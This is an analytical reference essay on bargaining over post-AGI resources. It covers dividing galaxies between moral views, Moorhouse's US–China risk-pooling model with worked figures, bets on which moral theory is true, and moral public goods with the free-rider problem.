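The argument depends on *h*, which Forethought expects to be low for linear views. Today, good health and a decent income help people on almost any theory of wellbeing, which makes the theories look closer than they are. With much more powerful technology, somebody who wanted only pleasure might design minds in a state of undifferentiated bliss, with hardly any preferences, while somebody who wanted wisdom might design something completely different. MacAskill points out that nobody knows whether the best use of resources is a planet with a long history or a brief, simple experience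 of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. If the hedonists' ideal is the sugar cube, giving each blissful mind a long education could take many times more resources, and *h* would be a small fraction.

Parties with bounded value can accept a much less efficient shared design. If it achieves only a tenth of what a purpose-built one would, they can build ten times as much of it and still come close to their maximum value. Hybrid goods are therefore easiest to find for these parties, but they also need them least because they could do well by splitting the galaxies.

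The limit on *h* also explains why people with similar creeds may gain less from trade than people with dissimilar ones. Annie and Bob, who worship rival deities and think nobody can worship both, have an *h* of zero. They might not gain from trading locations either, because people with closely related religions may want the same holy places. Annie and the environmentalist Claudia, however, might both do well with a devout society that lives lightly in a protected forest. If each rates it at 0.8 of her ideal, they both go from 0.5 to 0.8 (this reference's arithmetic, with an invented rating).

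### How quickly real wants are satisfied

The most attractive divisions therefore need at least one easily satisfied party, and many people seem to fit that description. MacAskill cites surveys in which the amount people would pay for a charitable project often hardly changed with its size. He also describes a choice between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a gamble with a 1-in-100,000 chance of a near-perfect future and extinction otherwise. On a linear view the gamble is far more valuable, because the utopia occupies only one solar system. That conclusion seems fanatical, which MacAskill treats as a reason to take bounded views seriously. But he concedes that ignoring scale might be a mistake that people would correct if they thought harder.

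The same people may have linear preferences that affect their spending only when they are much richer. Suppose a man gets diminishing returns from spending on himself but values some other goal linearly, and once he has spent $10 million on himself, he values the next dollar equally either way. With $5 million he spends everything on himself. With $20 million he spends half on the other goal, and with $10 billion he spends 99.9 percent on it (this reference's arithmetic). After AGI, many people might control far more than that, so their linear goals could determine how most of the universe is used, even if those goals hardly affect what they do today.

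Present-day billionaires don't behave like this man, at least if his linear goal is charitable. Forethought puts their total wealth at around $16 trillion. A real return of 5 percent would bring in $800 billion a year without reducing the principal. They give only about $50 billion a year to charity, roughly 6 percent of that income. Forethought also reports very little correlation between wealth and the share that people give, and says it may even be negative within rich countries.

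These figures are weak evidence about the shape of anyone's value curve. Billionaires keep much of the other 94 percent invested rather than spending it on themselves, often in companies they want to keep controlling, and some plan to give more later or when they die. They might give little because they don't care much about good causes, or because they have a linear desire for something else, such as control. Billionaires are also an unusual group, and nobody has ever had a galaxy's resources to allocate. Forethought concludes only that greater wealth may not raise the share people give.

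Selfish wants can also be linear. Forethought gives the examples of someone who thinks 2,000 years of bliss is twice as good as 1,000, and someone who collects galaxies for their own sake. Others might want more galaxy-sized works of art than their rivals have. This last want is especially bad for a settlement, because if two rivals each care only about having more than the other, no number of galaxies can satisfy both.

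Forethought's rough guess is that altruists would be about ten times as common among people with roughly linear wants of any kind as in the general population. If one person in a hundred is altruistic, for example, then about one in ten people with linear wants would be an altruist, and the other nine would want something else.

People who are content with little may also be wrong about what they will want later. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* treats it as a serious loss if humanity is left with a sliver of the universe, however comfortable life there might be. People there could never grow into minds as powerful as the superintelligences outside, because they would not have enough matter for the computation. After the stars burn out, their stock of resources would also limit how long they could live. Someone who expects to live for eighty years can ignore these limits, but someone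 who might live for trillions may come to wish that the negotiators had asked for more.

### Minding what happens elsewhere

The galaxy division assumes that each party cares only about its own region. The majority in the Milky Way has to be content with whatever the utilitarians do everywhere else, even if they fill billions of galaxies with minds that feel only bliss. Some people would not be content with any such division. MacAskill notes that certain environmentalists, and people who prioritize preventing suffering, might see widespread space settlement as a catastrophe whoever carried it out. They may want most of the universe kept as a permanent nature reserve, while others would see that as wasting almost all of it.

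Whether a party prefers the division to a lottery depends on how much it minds what happens elsewhere. Suppose the majority's own galaxy is worth 1 to it, and it loses *D* if the utilitarians carry out their plans across nearly all of the universe. The division is then worth 1 − *D* to the majority, while an even lottery between 1 and −*D* is worth 0.5 − 0.5*D* on average. The division is better as long as *D* is less than 1. If the majority minds what happens elsewhere as much as it values its own galaxy, its entire gain disappears, and if it minds more, it prefers the lottery (this reference's arithmetic).

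Caring about what happens in other regions doesn't always prevent a deal, and is most likely to prevent one when the party that cares is strong. If the majority had only a 10 percent chance of winning, it would still prefer the division unless *D* were greater than 9, because the utilitarians would probably carry out their plans anyway. With a 90 percent chance, it would refuse the division if *D* were more than about 0.11, since it could probably stop the utilitarians by winning (this reference's arithmetic).

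How bad another region seems can also depend on how a person combines good and bad. Some people would subtract all the bad in the universe from all the good before judging the total, so a large amount of good can make up for a little suffering. Others would judge the good and the bad separately, each with diminishing returns. MacAskill and Moorhouse show how demanding the second approach can be. Suppose a common-sense utopia around one star gets at least halfway to the ceiling on good, and an equal amount of bad gets at least halfway to the ceiling on bad. If a civilisation around all 10²² stars within reach puts just one part in 10²² of its resources to bad uses, the bad still adds up to a whole star system's worth, which takes away at least half of the maximum value. A person who judges good and bad this way would be easily satisfied with a small utopia of their own, but would still object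 strongly to almost any bad in other people's regions.

The economist Amartya Sen described a related problem in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). He imagined two men, one of them a prude, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the other man read it. The other man would enjoy reading it, but would get more enjoyment from knowing that the prude had to read it. If each man decides for himself whether to read it, the prude doesn't and the other man does. Yet both would prefer that only the prude read it, so letting each person decide his own affairs leads to an outcome that both consider worse than an available alternative.

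Regions could take the place of the two men in Sen's paradox. Suppose a strict society thinks it degrading to create minds that feel only bliss, but would rather create a few under its own supervision than let its permissive neighbour do so. The permissive society would like to create some, but would prefer that its strict neighbour did. If each controls its own region, only the permissive society creates them, although both would prefer that only the strict society did. Another deal could fix this, but each society would have to give up control of a decision inside its own borders. Each would also be tempted to cheat, since the strict society would rather create none and the permissive society would still like some of its own. Sen's paradox shows that once people care about each other's regions, complete local control can lead to an outcome both sides like less than another they could have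 reached, but it doesn't show that regions are a bad idea.

### A region for a dictator

The most serious reason to care about another region is the people who live there. In August 2026, a critic of Plan A, a proposed treaty between AI powers, objected that such deals might give an autocracy power forever. If China received a fraction of the universe to use as it wished, perhaps in proportion to its population, a dictator might gain arbitrary power over as many as 10⁵² future people. The critic found this deeply wrong even if those people's lives were worth living, but conceded that a dictator might not want to use the resources harmfully, and had no better plan.

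Suppose that without a deal, the autocracy would have a 50 percent chance of winning the whole universe in a race, and that the deal would give it 17 percent, roughly China's share of the world's population. On average, the deal cuts the number of people under the dictator by about two thirds. But the deal also makes it certain, rather than 50 percent likely, that a vast number of people will live under a permanent dictatorship (this reference's arithmetic). Somebody who wants as few people as possible, on average, to live under a dictator would take the deal, but somebody who thinks that one permanent dictatorship already ruins most of the future would prefer the race, because it might produce none.

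If the autocracy had only a 10 percent chance of winning, the deal would increase both the chance of a permanent dictatorship and the expected number of people living under one. Enforcement strengthens the objection, because a treaty that reliably keeps invaders out of a region also keeps out anyone who might come to free its inhabitants.

A possible reply is that the parties can agree on limits that apply in every region. Shulman and Bostrom propose something similar for humans and digital minds. They think a consensus policy should make it harder to produce misery efficiently, even if humans lose something as a result. People can flourish without creating minds whose lives are superhumanly bad, and many moral views give great weight to avoiding such misery. The same reasoning applies to two governments. A ruler who has no interest in torturing digital minds loses very little by accepting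 a ban on it, and the ban may be worth a great deal to the other side.

A dictator would object much more to other limits, such as a right to leave the region. This right would protect its inhabitants better than almost any list of forbidden acts, since people could escape abuses that the negotiators never thought of. But a ruler who values having power over people would see it as a large concession. Suppose he has an even chance of winning the race and values total victory at 1. If a region with free exit is worth 0.6 to him, he gains by accepting it. If it is worth only 0.4, he would rather race, and the other side must either drop the condition or offer something else (this reference's arithmetic). A small traditional culture might also object to free exit, because it could disappear if most of its children left.

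Limits on conduct can also go too far. If the strong parties may forbid anything they dislike, they can take away what made a region worth having for a minority. A workable agreement would probably have to mainly forbid acts that some parties find terrible and hardly anyone values, such as deliberate cruelty, and leave most other differences alone.

How well such limits must work depends on how someone weighs good against bad. In draft work, MacAskill estimates that bad things such as suffering should count for about 4 to 10 times as much as good things such as happiness. Suppose both take the same resources to produce, and all of a region's resources go to one or the other. The region is then worse than an empty one if more than 20 percent of its resources produce suffering, when bad counts 4 times as much, or more than about 9 percent, when it counts 10 times as much (this reference's arithmetic).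 Inspectors who prevented most abuses would therefore do a great deal of good in the view of someone who adds up good and bad, but one overlooked star system could make the deal unacceptable to someone who judges them separately.

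## A US–China agreement made before either side wins

Dividing galaxies works best when the parties want different things, or when at least one is easily satisfied. Two governments that want exactly the same things can still have a reason to make a deal, because each may prefer a guaranteed share to a race it could lose.

Fin Moorhouse of Forethought worked through this case in March 2026. In his example, the United States and China each hold 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage and end up with 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. Both powers know this and agree on the odds. Each values *r* units at log₁₀ *r*, so going from 10 units to 100 is as good as going from 1,000 to 10,000. On this scale, 1 unit is worth 0, 100 units are worth 2 and 10,000 units are worth 4.

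### What the race is worth to each side

If the odds are even, each power has a 50 percent chance of 4 and a 50 percent chance of 0, so the race is worth 2. A guaranteed 100 units is also worth 2, which makes 100 units the certainty equivalent of the race, the guaranteed amount that a party finds as good as the gamble. Racing would bring each power about 5,000 units on average, but the harm of falling from 100 units to 1 would equal the benefit of rising from 100 to 10,000.

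A deal has 10,000 units to divide, and 200 of them are enough to leave both powers as well off as the race would. The other 9,800 are surplus. With an even split, each power gets 92 percent of the value it places on total victory, compared with 50 percent from the race (this reference's arithmetic).

For other odds, if the US wins with probability *p*, the race is worth 4*p* to the US and 4(1 − *p*) to China. The certainty equivalents are 10⁴ᵖ and 10⁴⁽¹⁻ᵖ⁾ units, and the surplus is 10,000 minus their sum.

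| US chance of winning | Least the US will accept | Least China will accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

(The surpluses are Moorhouse's. This reference worked out the other figures from his formulas.)

The surplus shrinks as the odds become lopsided, because the favourite demands more while the underdog was already willing to take very little. Moorhouse calculates that both sides prefer an even split to the race as long as the US chance of winning is between about 8 and 92 percent. Outside that range they can still agree, but only on terms that favour the leader. If the US had a 90 percent chance, the Nash bargain would give it about 88 percent of the resources and China 12 percent. China would value that share at 77 percent of total victory, compared with only 10 percent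 for the race (this reference's arithmetic).

These gains come from pooling risk and don't require moral disagreement, so two governments with identical values would have the same 9,800 units to share. Mutual insurance works the same way, with households paying into a common pot and whoever suffers a fire drawing from it. In a race, the parties' fortunes are opposed, but Moorhouse points out that they don't have to be. Two risk-averse parties can gain from pooling as long as their fortunes don't rise and fall exactly together.

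The deal matters less directly for moral trade, because a power that takes everything has no one to trade with. If two powers with different values both keep large holdings, they can later exchange regions and types of resources based on those differences.

### What waiting costs, and who gains from it

Both powers will learn more about who is ahead as time passes. Moorhouse argues that this lowers the expected surplus from an agreement, whatever the odds are today.

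His first step is that next year's estimate of the odds may be higher or lower than today's, but on average it is the same. If both sides put the US chance at 80 percent but expected to put it at 85 percent next year, they should already put it at 85. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale. The second step is that the surplus falls faster and faster as the odds move towards certainty. A move towards certainty therefore reduces the surplus more than an equal move towards even odds would increase it.

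Suppose the US chance of winning is 80 percent, and next year's news will change it to either 70 or 90 percent with equal probability. The surplus today is 8,409 units. At 70 percent it would rise by 944, but at 90 percent it would fall by 2,392. On average, waiting reduces it to 7,685 (this reference's arithmetic).

The stronger side may still want to wait. Suppose each power receives the least it would accept plus half of the surplus. The US would get 5,789 units today. After the news, it would get 5,308 if the news is bad or 6,989 if it is good. The average is 6,148, so waiting gains the US 359 units on average and China loses the same amount. The US gains because good news raises its minimum from 1,585 units to 3,981, while bad news lowers it only to 631. China's minimum is a handful of units in either case, so nearly all of its share comes from the surplus (this reference's arithmetic).

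Moorhouse replies that China can use the surplus saved by avoiding delay to offer the US better terms to settle now. This part of the argument seems too optimistic. A deal next year would still divide all 10,000 units, so waiting destroys no resources as long as the powers eventually sign. But waiting makes the terms uncertain, which both powers dislike. If China offers 6,148 units today, each power gets the average share it would expect later, without the risk. Both are better off, so Moorhouse's conclusion still holds. But the benefit of signing now is worth only about 150 units in this example, much less than the expected fall of 724 in the surplus (this reference's arithmetic).

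The leader's reason to wait also depends on how the powers would divide the gains. Under the Nash bargain, the US would get 78.5 percent of the resources if it signed today and either 69 or 88.5 percent if it signed next year. Next year's average is almost the same as today's share, so a risk-averse US would rather sign now (this reference's arithmetic).

A bigger danger is that one of the powers wins before they sign. Moorhouse also assumes that both powers have the same information. His argument doesn't cover a government that has a reason to stall because it privately expects its position to improve, perhaps through a secret program.

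### Other value curves and mistaken odds

The figure of 9,800 depends heavily on the logarithm. The table shows the same calculation for the bounded curve used earlier, *r*/(*r* + 10), and for square-root and linear value.

| | Bounded | Logarithmic | Square root | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus at 50% odds | 9,976 | 9,800 | 4,900 | none |
| Surplus at 90% odds | 9,899 | 6,016 | 1,763 | none |
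| Surplus at 99% odds | 9,017 | 879 | 193 | none |
| Refuses an even split if it puts its own chance above | 99.9% | 92% | 70% | 50% |

(This reference's arithmetic, except for the logarithmic figures.)

If a power's value is the square root of the resources it holds, winning 10,000 units is worth 100 and losing with 1 unit is worth 1. An even race is then worth 50.5, the same as a guaranteed 2,550 units. Two such powers need about 5,100 units between them to match what they expect from racing, which leaves a surplus of about 4,900. Two powers with linear value each need the 5,000 units they expect from racing, which leaves no surplus. At the other extreme, an easily satisfied power would settle for a tenth of the resources even if it were 99 percent sure of victory.

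Only one of the powers needs to be averse to risk. If the US valued units linearly and China logarithmically, then at even odds the US would need about 5,000 units to accept a deal and China about 100, again leaving a surplus of about 4,900 (this reference's arithmetic). The linear power is in effect selling insurance to the cautious one. In Moorhouse's example, two people will each have 100 units if the world becomes very rich and 10 if it doesn't, with even odds. The cautious person, who values units logarithmically, gives the other 30 units in the rich world and receives 8 in the poor one. The linear person's average rises from 55 to 66 units. The cautious person has fewer units on average, but the new gamble is as good to them as a guaranteed 35.5, up from 31.6.

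Nobody has measured how much value a government places on each additional share of resources when it is bargaining over most of the future's resources. A government that wants security and comfort for its citizens might be close to the bounded curve. A government that wants to fill as much of the universe as possible with its own civilisation would be much closer to linear, so this kind of deal would offer it little.

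The last row of the table shows what happens when the sides disagree about the odds. With logarithmic value, half of the resources are worth 3.70 and racing is worth 4 times a party's estimate of its chance of winning, so the party refuses an even split if that estimate is above 92 percent. With square-root value, the limit is 70 percent. If both sides are above the limit, no division can satisfy them, because each demands more than half. If only one side is above it, they can often agree on an uneven split. With logarithmic value, a US that gave itself a 95 percent chance would need 6,310 units, and a China that gave itself 50 percent would need only 100 (this reference's arithmetic).

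Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese AI models behind American ones, yet many people still describe China as catching up or even winning. In Moorhouse's model, such pessimism would make a deal easier, because a US government with a 90 percent chance of winning that believed its chance was 60 percent would settle for 251 units instead of 3,981 (this reference's arithmetic). But Qian thinks that in practice, people who fear losing can always argue for getting further ahead before they accept any limits.

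Commentators also disagree about whether a close race makes cooperation easier. An article in Lawfare argues that countries near parity have to take the possibility of losing seriously, so those that fear domination should become less willing to race. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* argues instead that China is much more likely to cooperate on AI safety if the US is comfortably ahead. Lawfare could be right about the US and Noahpinion about China. As the US chance of winning rises from 50 to 90 percent, the least China will accept falls from 100 units to 2.5, while the least the US will accept rises about fortyfold.

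### Whether anyone could win outright

Moorhouse's model also assumes that the winner of the race takes practically everything. Suppose instead that the winner gets 70 percent of the resources and the loser gets 30 percent, and each power is equally likely to win. With logarithmic value, each would then need about 4,583 guaranteed units to give up the race, and the surplus would fall from 9,800 units to 835 (this reference's arithmetic). So the case for an early agreement is much stronger if the loser might lose everything.

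Space is one place where an early lead might become permanent. Industry on Earth will eventually reach limits such as waste heat, while a power with sole access to space could keep growing. Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026), in *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, examined two ways to keep rivals out. The gentler one is to occupy the best orbits and lunar sites first. They estimate that this would add only $49–73 billion, or 5 to 7 percent, to the cost of a rival's project of about $1 trillion.

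The other way is force. A first mover could station interceptors in orbit to destroy rockets as they leave the ground. Stone and colleagues estimate that this would cost $150–390 billion to set up, and $0.6–1.6 trillion over 20 years, if rivals use today's fixed launch sites. The US could afford it and is already pursuing a similar system for missile defence. Rivals could respond by launching rockets faster than the interceptors can destroy them, attacking the satellites, or threatening war on Earth.

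Stone and colleagues give about a 5 percent chance that the first mover gains a decisive strategic advantage in this way. They give 85 percent to a big lead that a well-resourced follower could still overcome, and 10 percent to a future in which space mostly reflects the existing balance of power on Earth. These are judgements about one route to dominance, and there may be others. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* expects that whoever first starts a Dyson swarm, an array of solar collectors around the Sun, would have a high chance of gaining a decisive advantage.

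Even a 5 percent chance of total victory nearly triples the surplus. Suppose the race has a 95 percent chance of ending in the 70/30 division and a 5 percent chance of ending with one side taking everything, with each side equally likely to come out ahead in either case. The surplus is then about 2,430 units, compared with 835 if total victory were impossible (this reference's arithmetic). The difference is this large because a power with logarithmic value would give up a lot to remove a 1-in-40 chance of losing nearly everything.

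The odds may also be far from even. Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026) discusses why SpaceX could give the US around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. Parrack expects the US to build the means to shut others out of space but choose not to use it.

The US has much more computing power for AI than China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, puts the ratio at about nine to one, and argues that this multiyear lead matters more than being a few months ahead in research. The Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts the ratio at roughly seven to one, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* at roughly sixteen to one.

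Nobody knows how to convert such a ratio into a chance of winning. If each side's chance were proportional to its computing power, the US would have an 88 percent chance at the lowest estimate, 90 percent at Parrack's and 94 percent at the highest. The surplus would be about 6,800, 6,000 or 4,200 units respectively, and at the highest estimate the US would refuse an even split (this reference's arithmetic).

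Computing power is only part of the race, though. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China only six to seven months behind, but says it would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow closely and learn from American work. According to The Freedom Frequency, China has also added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of electrical generating capacity since 2020, compared with roughly 200 in the US. If Chinese leaders expect to solve their chip shortage, they may think their long-run chances are much better than the present ratio suggests. Marcus's *China has all but caught up* argued in July 2026 that the race would converge on a tie, in which case neither side has much risk of losing to insure against.

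*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the American security think tank CNAS, questions whether building AGI first would be enough to win. It argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence. To do that, AGI would need to perform specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and sometimes the conversion might fail. The report also advises the US to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. If that succeeded, the first mover's lead might not last. AGI's arrival might not be a clear event that outsiders can observe, so both powers could stay uncertain for longer than Moorhouse's model suggests.

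Both governments also have to believe that the race could end in total defeat. CNAS reports that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but isn't the guiding aim of China's AI community, though it is in Silicon Valley. A government that doesn't expect AGI to decide everything has little reason to give up anything now for a share of the distant future. The two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, where either side could propose an agreement.

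### A bet on which moral theory is true

Another kind of early deal depends on the parties having different values. In Moorhouse's example, Ava and Ben each expect to hold 50 units of resources. There is a 10 percent chance that a totalist view of ethics, such as total utilitarianism, turns out to be correct. Ava thinks each unit would do 100 times as much good if it is. Ben values each unit the same either way.

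Ben gives Ava all 50 of the units he would have if the theory is true, and she gives him 6 of the units she would have if it is false. Ben's average holding rises from 50 units to 50.4, because he now has a 90 percent chance of having 56. Ava now has 100 units if the theory is true and 44 if it is false. The good she expects to do rises from 545 to about 1,040.

Her gain is slightly less than twofold. She starts with half of the resources in the outcome where the theory is true, and Ben has only the other half to trade, so her gain could never exceed twofold, no matter how much more a unit of resources could achieve in that outcome. Two great powers of similar size would face the same limit.

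In a large market with many people like Ben, she could do better. At fair prices, she could exchange one unit that she gives up only if the theory is false for nine units that she receives only if it is true, because the theory is nine times as likely to be false. By trading away all 50 of her units in the case where it is false, she could gain 450 in the case where it is true, for a total of 500, ten times what she started with. Her expected impact would rise about ninefold. The limit is 1/*q*, where *q* is the probability that the theory is true. Moorhouse notes that she could gain at most about tenfold even if each unit did 10¹⁰⁰ times as much good.

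If Ava starts with a share *s* of all resources, her holdings in the important outcome can grow by a factor of at most 1/*s* or 1/*q*, whichever is smaller (this reference's arithmetic). So these bets are most useful to small groups with unlikely views. A power that holds 90 percent of the resources, or whose favoured theory is 90 percent likely to be true, can gain at most about 11 percent.

The parties also need a way to settle the bet. People rarely all accept the same answer to a moral question, so Moorhouse suggests that Ava and Ben agree in advance on a future AI model to judge the bet, the wording of the question, and tests of the model's fairness. The model could decide for either of them or cancel the bet. Governments might struggle to accept this, because whoever trains the model has some influence over the verdict.

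In a comment on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (finm, 2026), Moorhouse's summary of his essay, a reader called OscarD proposed a much larger bet of this kind. The US and China would jointly build one superintelligence, teach it from both Western and Chinese texts, and let it reflect on what is right. Each government presumably believes that good reflection would favour its own ideals. If each is 70 percent sure of this, each expects more from the joint project than from a race with even odds, even if its value is linear (this reference's arithmetic). But at least one of them must be overconfident, since the two estimates add to 140 percent. OscarD also argued that a single system would avoid the wars and threats that two separate powers might carry into space.

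### Signing before anyone understands the terms

The main objection to all of these deals is that people would make permanent decisions before they were wise enough to. A party might come to see that its reasoning was poor when it signed, for example because it underestimated how much it would later want. Moorhouse distinguishes this from ordinary bad luck. A household that buys fire insurance and never has a fire has lost money but made no mistake in buying the policy.

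Post-Soviet Russia is a discouraging precedent. In the 1990s the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little money, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Governments have better advisers than those citizens did, but the officials who sign an agreement may rely on AI advice they don't fully understand.

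Moorhouse suggests that no individual should be able to stake more than, say, 10 percent of their eventual claim on future resources, so that even a very foolish deal would leave them with the rest.

A similar cap on the two powers would preserve most of the benefit of pooling risk. Suppose each promises the other a tenth of whatever it ends up with, so the winner keeps 9,000 units and the loser gets about 1,000. If the odds are even and value is logarithmic, this deal is as good for each power as a guaranteed 3,000 units, and it captures 87 percent of the gain from an even split. A promise of just 1 percent would capture 59 percent of the gain, because the first few units are by far the most valuable to a loser with almost nothing. With square-root value, the 10 percent promise still captures 63 percent (this reference's arithmetic).

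When both sides are overconfident, a modest promise is also easier to agree on than a large one. With logarithmic value, each power could be 98 percent sure of winning and still prefer a deal in which each promises the other a tenth if it wins, although both would refuse an even split (this reference's arithmetic).

The parties could also include a voiding clause, which would cancel the deal if an agreed future AI model judged it to have been a mistake. But the winner will regret having promised anything, and if that regret were enough to void the deal, the deal would not insure either side against losing. So the model would have to consider only what the parties could have known when they signed, which Moorhouse admits is hard to separate from hindsight.

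The two powers could also give the first agreement an expiry date. It might cover only the resources likely to be useful within 20 years, with a commitment to negotiate again near the end of that period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be to them. But if one power is far ahead when the talks resume, it can demand terms that reflect its lead. Both powers would therefore have a reason to race for the strongest position before the deadline, and the agreement's insurance against falling behind would end when one of them might need it.

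Michael Dickens, another reader in the forum discussion, thought that governments willing to cooperate this closely should agree not to build superintelligence until there is a broad consensus on how to make it safely. They could decide afterwards what it should do. A halt would also help bargaining, because the powers could think about their values while the outcome of the race remained open. Each side's odds of winning could still change during the halt, since both could go on building chip factories and power stations.

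Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested in the same discussion that the parties specify only general principles of exchange and trust wiser successors to interpret them fairly. The powers can leave the use of the resources to their successors in this way, and Moorhouse suggests that early deals could cover only ownership. But if they also leave each side's share open, their successors may settle it once they already know who has won.

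## A million owners paying for one shared good

If two parties have rival aims and value resources linearly, even a design that suits both can at most double what each gets from an equal split. The possible gains are much larger when many parties share a wish, even a weak one. Tom Davidson, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor worked through such a case in Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026).

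They imagine a society of a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Owners can use their galaxies for a private project, such as running simulated copies of themselves, or for something everyone values, such as civilisations full of happy people. Both kinds of value grow in proportion to the resources used. Each owner values their own private project a thousand times as much as the shared good, and cares almost nothing about anyone else's project.

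Suppose one galaxy of the shared good is worth 1 unit to each owner. If they all pursue private projects, each gets 1,000 units. If they all switch to the shared good, each gets 1,000,000 units, because there are a million galaxies of it. Each owner ends up with a thousand times as much value by their own standards, without becoming any less selfish.

More generally, if *N* equal owners each value a private project *R* times as much as the shared good, switching to the shared good changes each owner's value from *R* units to *N*. This multiplies it by *N*/*R*, so they gain only if *N* is greater than *R*. If *R* is 1,000, 500 owners would each fall from 1,000 units to 500, and 1,001 owners would barely gain (this reference's arithmetic). Forethought is very unsure how large *R* would be. It finds ratios of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible, and a few billion somewhat plausible.

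### Friedman's poor and Christiano's peasants

The shared good in this example is a moral public good, meaning something many people want for moral reasons, no matter who pays for it. Present-day examples include relieving poverty in distant countries and ending factory farming.

Forethought traces the idea to the economist Milton Friedman. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), Friedman wrote that the sight of poverty distressed him, and that he benefited equally from its relief whether he or someone else paid. People might therefore all be willing to contribute, but only if assured that everyone else would. He thought public pressure could solve this problem in a small community, but much less easily in a large, impersonal one. Hochman and Rodgers developed the point in *Pareto Optimal Redistribution* (1969).

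The AI researcher Paul Christiano named such goods in *Moral public goods* (2020). He imagined a kingdom of a thousand nobles and a million peasants, where each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants. Wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, so a dollar does a peasant 10,000 times as much good as it does a noble. But each noble cares as much about himself as about all the peasants together, so he cares a million times as much about himself as about any one peasant.

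A noble who gives $1 to the peasants gets one cent's worth of satisfaction. If a tax takes $1 from each of the 1,000 nobles, the peasants receive $1,000, which is worth $10 to each noble (this reference's arithmetic). So every noble would refuse to give voluntarily but would vote for the tax. If there were fewer than 100 nobles, they would vote against the tax too.

### Why each owner would rather not pay

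If one owner in the million-owner society keeps a private project while all the others switch, that owner gets 999,999 units from the others' galaxies and 1,000 from their own. The total is 1,000,999, compared with 1,000,000 for joining in. Holding out gains an owner 999 units whatever the others do, because contributing a galaxy means giving up 1,000 units to get 1. If everyone reasons this way, each owner ends up with 1,000.

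This is the free-rider problem. People can sometimes avoid it by shutting out those who don't pay. Harbour fees may once have helped pay for lighthouses, for example, since ships that used the harbour got the full benefit of the light. Nobody can do this with a moral public good, because once it exists, everyone who wanted it to exist has what they wanted.

Taxation solves the problem by forcing every owner to contribute, so nobody can keep a galaxy while the others give theirs up. But it also takes from people who don't want the good. If 400,000 of the million owners cared nothing for it, a full tax would still give the other 600,000 their thousandfold gain, but the 400,000 would lose everything, so for them it would not be a moral trade. The government could exempt them and still leave the supporters with a 600-fold gain (this reference's arithmetic), but then any owner could keep a galaxy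 by claiming not to care.

Social norms might lead people to contribute without being taxed. People give to win praise, to avoid disapproval, or because they like to think of themselves as cooperative. Forethought doubts that this would work at the scale needed, since social pressure is probably strongest in communities of hundreds or thousands, and the shared good might need millions of contributors. Norms also develop without anyone designing them, so they may support some arbitrary goal instead. If a norm is too demanding or its penalties are too harsh, people can't easily renegotiate it.

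Forethought was at first more hopeful about voluntary contracts, since superintelligent AI could make them cheap and reliable. The obvious option is an assurance contract, in which each person agrees to pay only if enough others sign. If everyone must sign, nobody can free-ride, but a single refusal cancels the deal. In a large population, somebody will probably refuse, either out of stubbornness or because the organisers misjudged what that person wanted. If only 90 percent must sign, each person may refuse in the hope that enough others will sign and pay for the good.

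Forethought modelled the version that requires 90 percent of people to sign. In one example, 1,000 people each value a dollar spent on the shared good at one cent, and each signer pays $1 if at least 900 sign. Each person then gets at least $9 worth of the shared good. If everyone has the same probability of signing, and nobody could do better by changing their own probability, the contract takes effect only about 33 percent of the time.

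Larger populations can do much better or much worse. With 100 million people who value a dollar of shared spending at a tenth of a cent, the contract succeeds 99 percent of the time. If they value it at a thousandth of a cent, a successful contract would still give each person $900 worth for $1, but Forethought puts the chance of success at 0.001 percent. The model's formula gives about 0.1 percent (this reference's arithmetic).

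The size of the benefit therefore doesn't reliably predict whether people will sign. In a bigger group, each signature is less likely to be decisive. For the contract to have an even chance of success, each person must get about $380 of benefit for every dollar they pay if there are a million people, and about $3,800 if there are 100 million. The million owners would get $900, so their contract would succeed about 81 percent of the time (this reference's arithmetic). That is much better than Forethought's general pessimism suggests. But the model has a second stable outcome, in which nobody signs because nobody expects anyone else to.

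Other designs have similar weaknesses. Some contracts pay signers a small sum if the deal fails, but this does little to deter people from holding out in the hope that it will succeed without them. Quadratic funding attracts donors by matching their gifts, but someone has to supply the matching money. Saijo and Yamato proved in 2010 that, for certain kinds of one-round arrangement, no voluntary scheme can guarantee that everyone contributes. Forethought thinks a scheme with several rounds, in which people can see who has already paid, might work, but it has spent less time on these.

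Advanced technology might also create a new way to free-ride by letting people edit their own values. Someone who expects an organiser to propose a deal could stop caring about the shared good beforehand. The organiser would see that this person will refuse, leave them out, and fund the good with other people's money. If people's past values could be checked, the organiser could promise in advance to include everyone who ever cared. But then the organiser and the owners would each have a reason to commit first. Forethought suspects that this problem may have no solution, and for now prefers governments that can tax.

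### Two rulers, or two hundred million citizens

If two rulers each control half of all resources and answer to nobody, both gain from switching to the shared good only if each values it more than half as much as a private project. If they value it at 60 percent as much, a joint switch raises each ruler's payoff from 1 to 1.2. If they value it at only a thousandth as much, as the million owners do, the same switch lowers each ruler's payoff from 1 to 0.002 (this reference's arithmetic).

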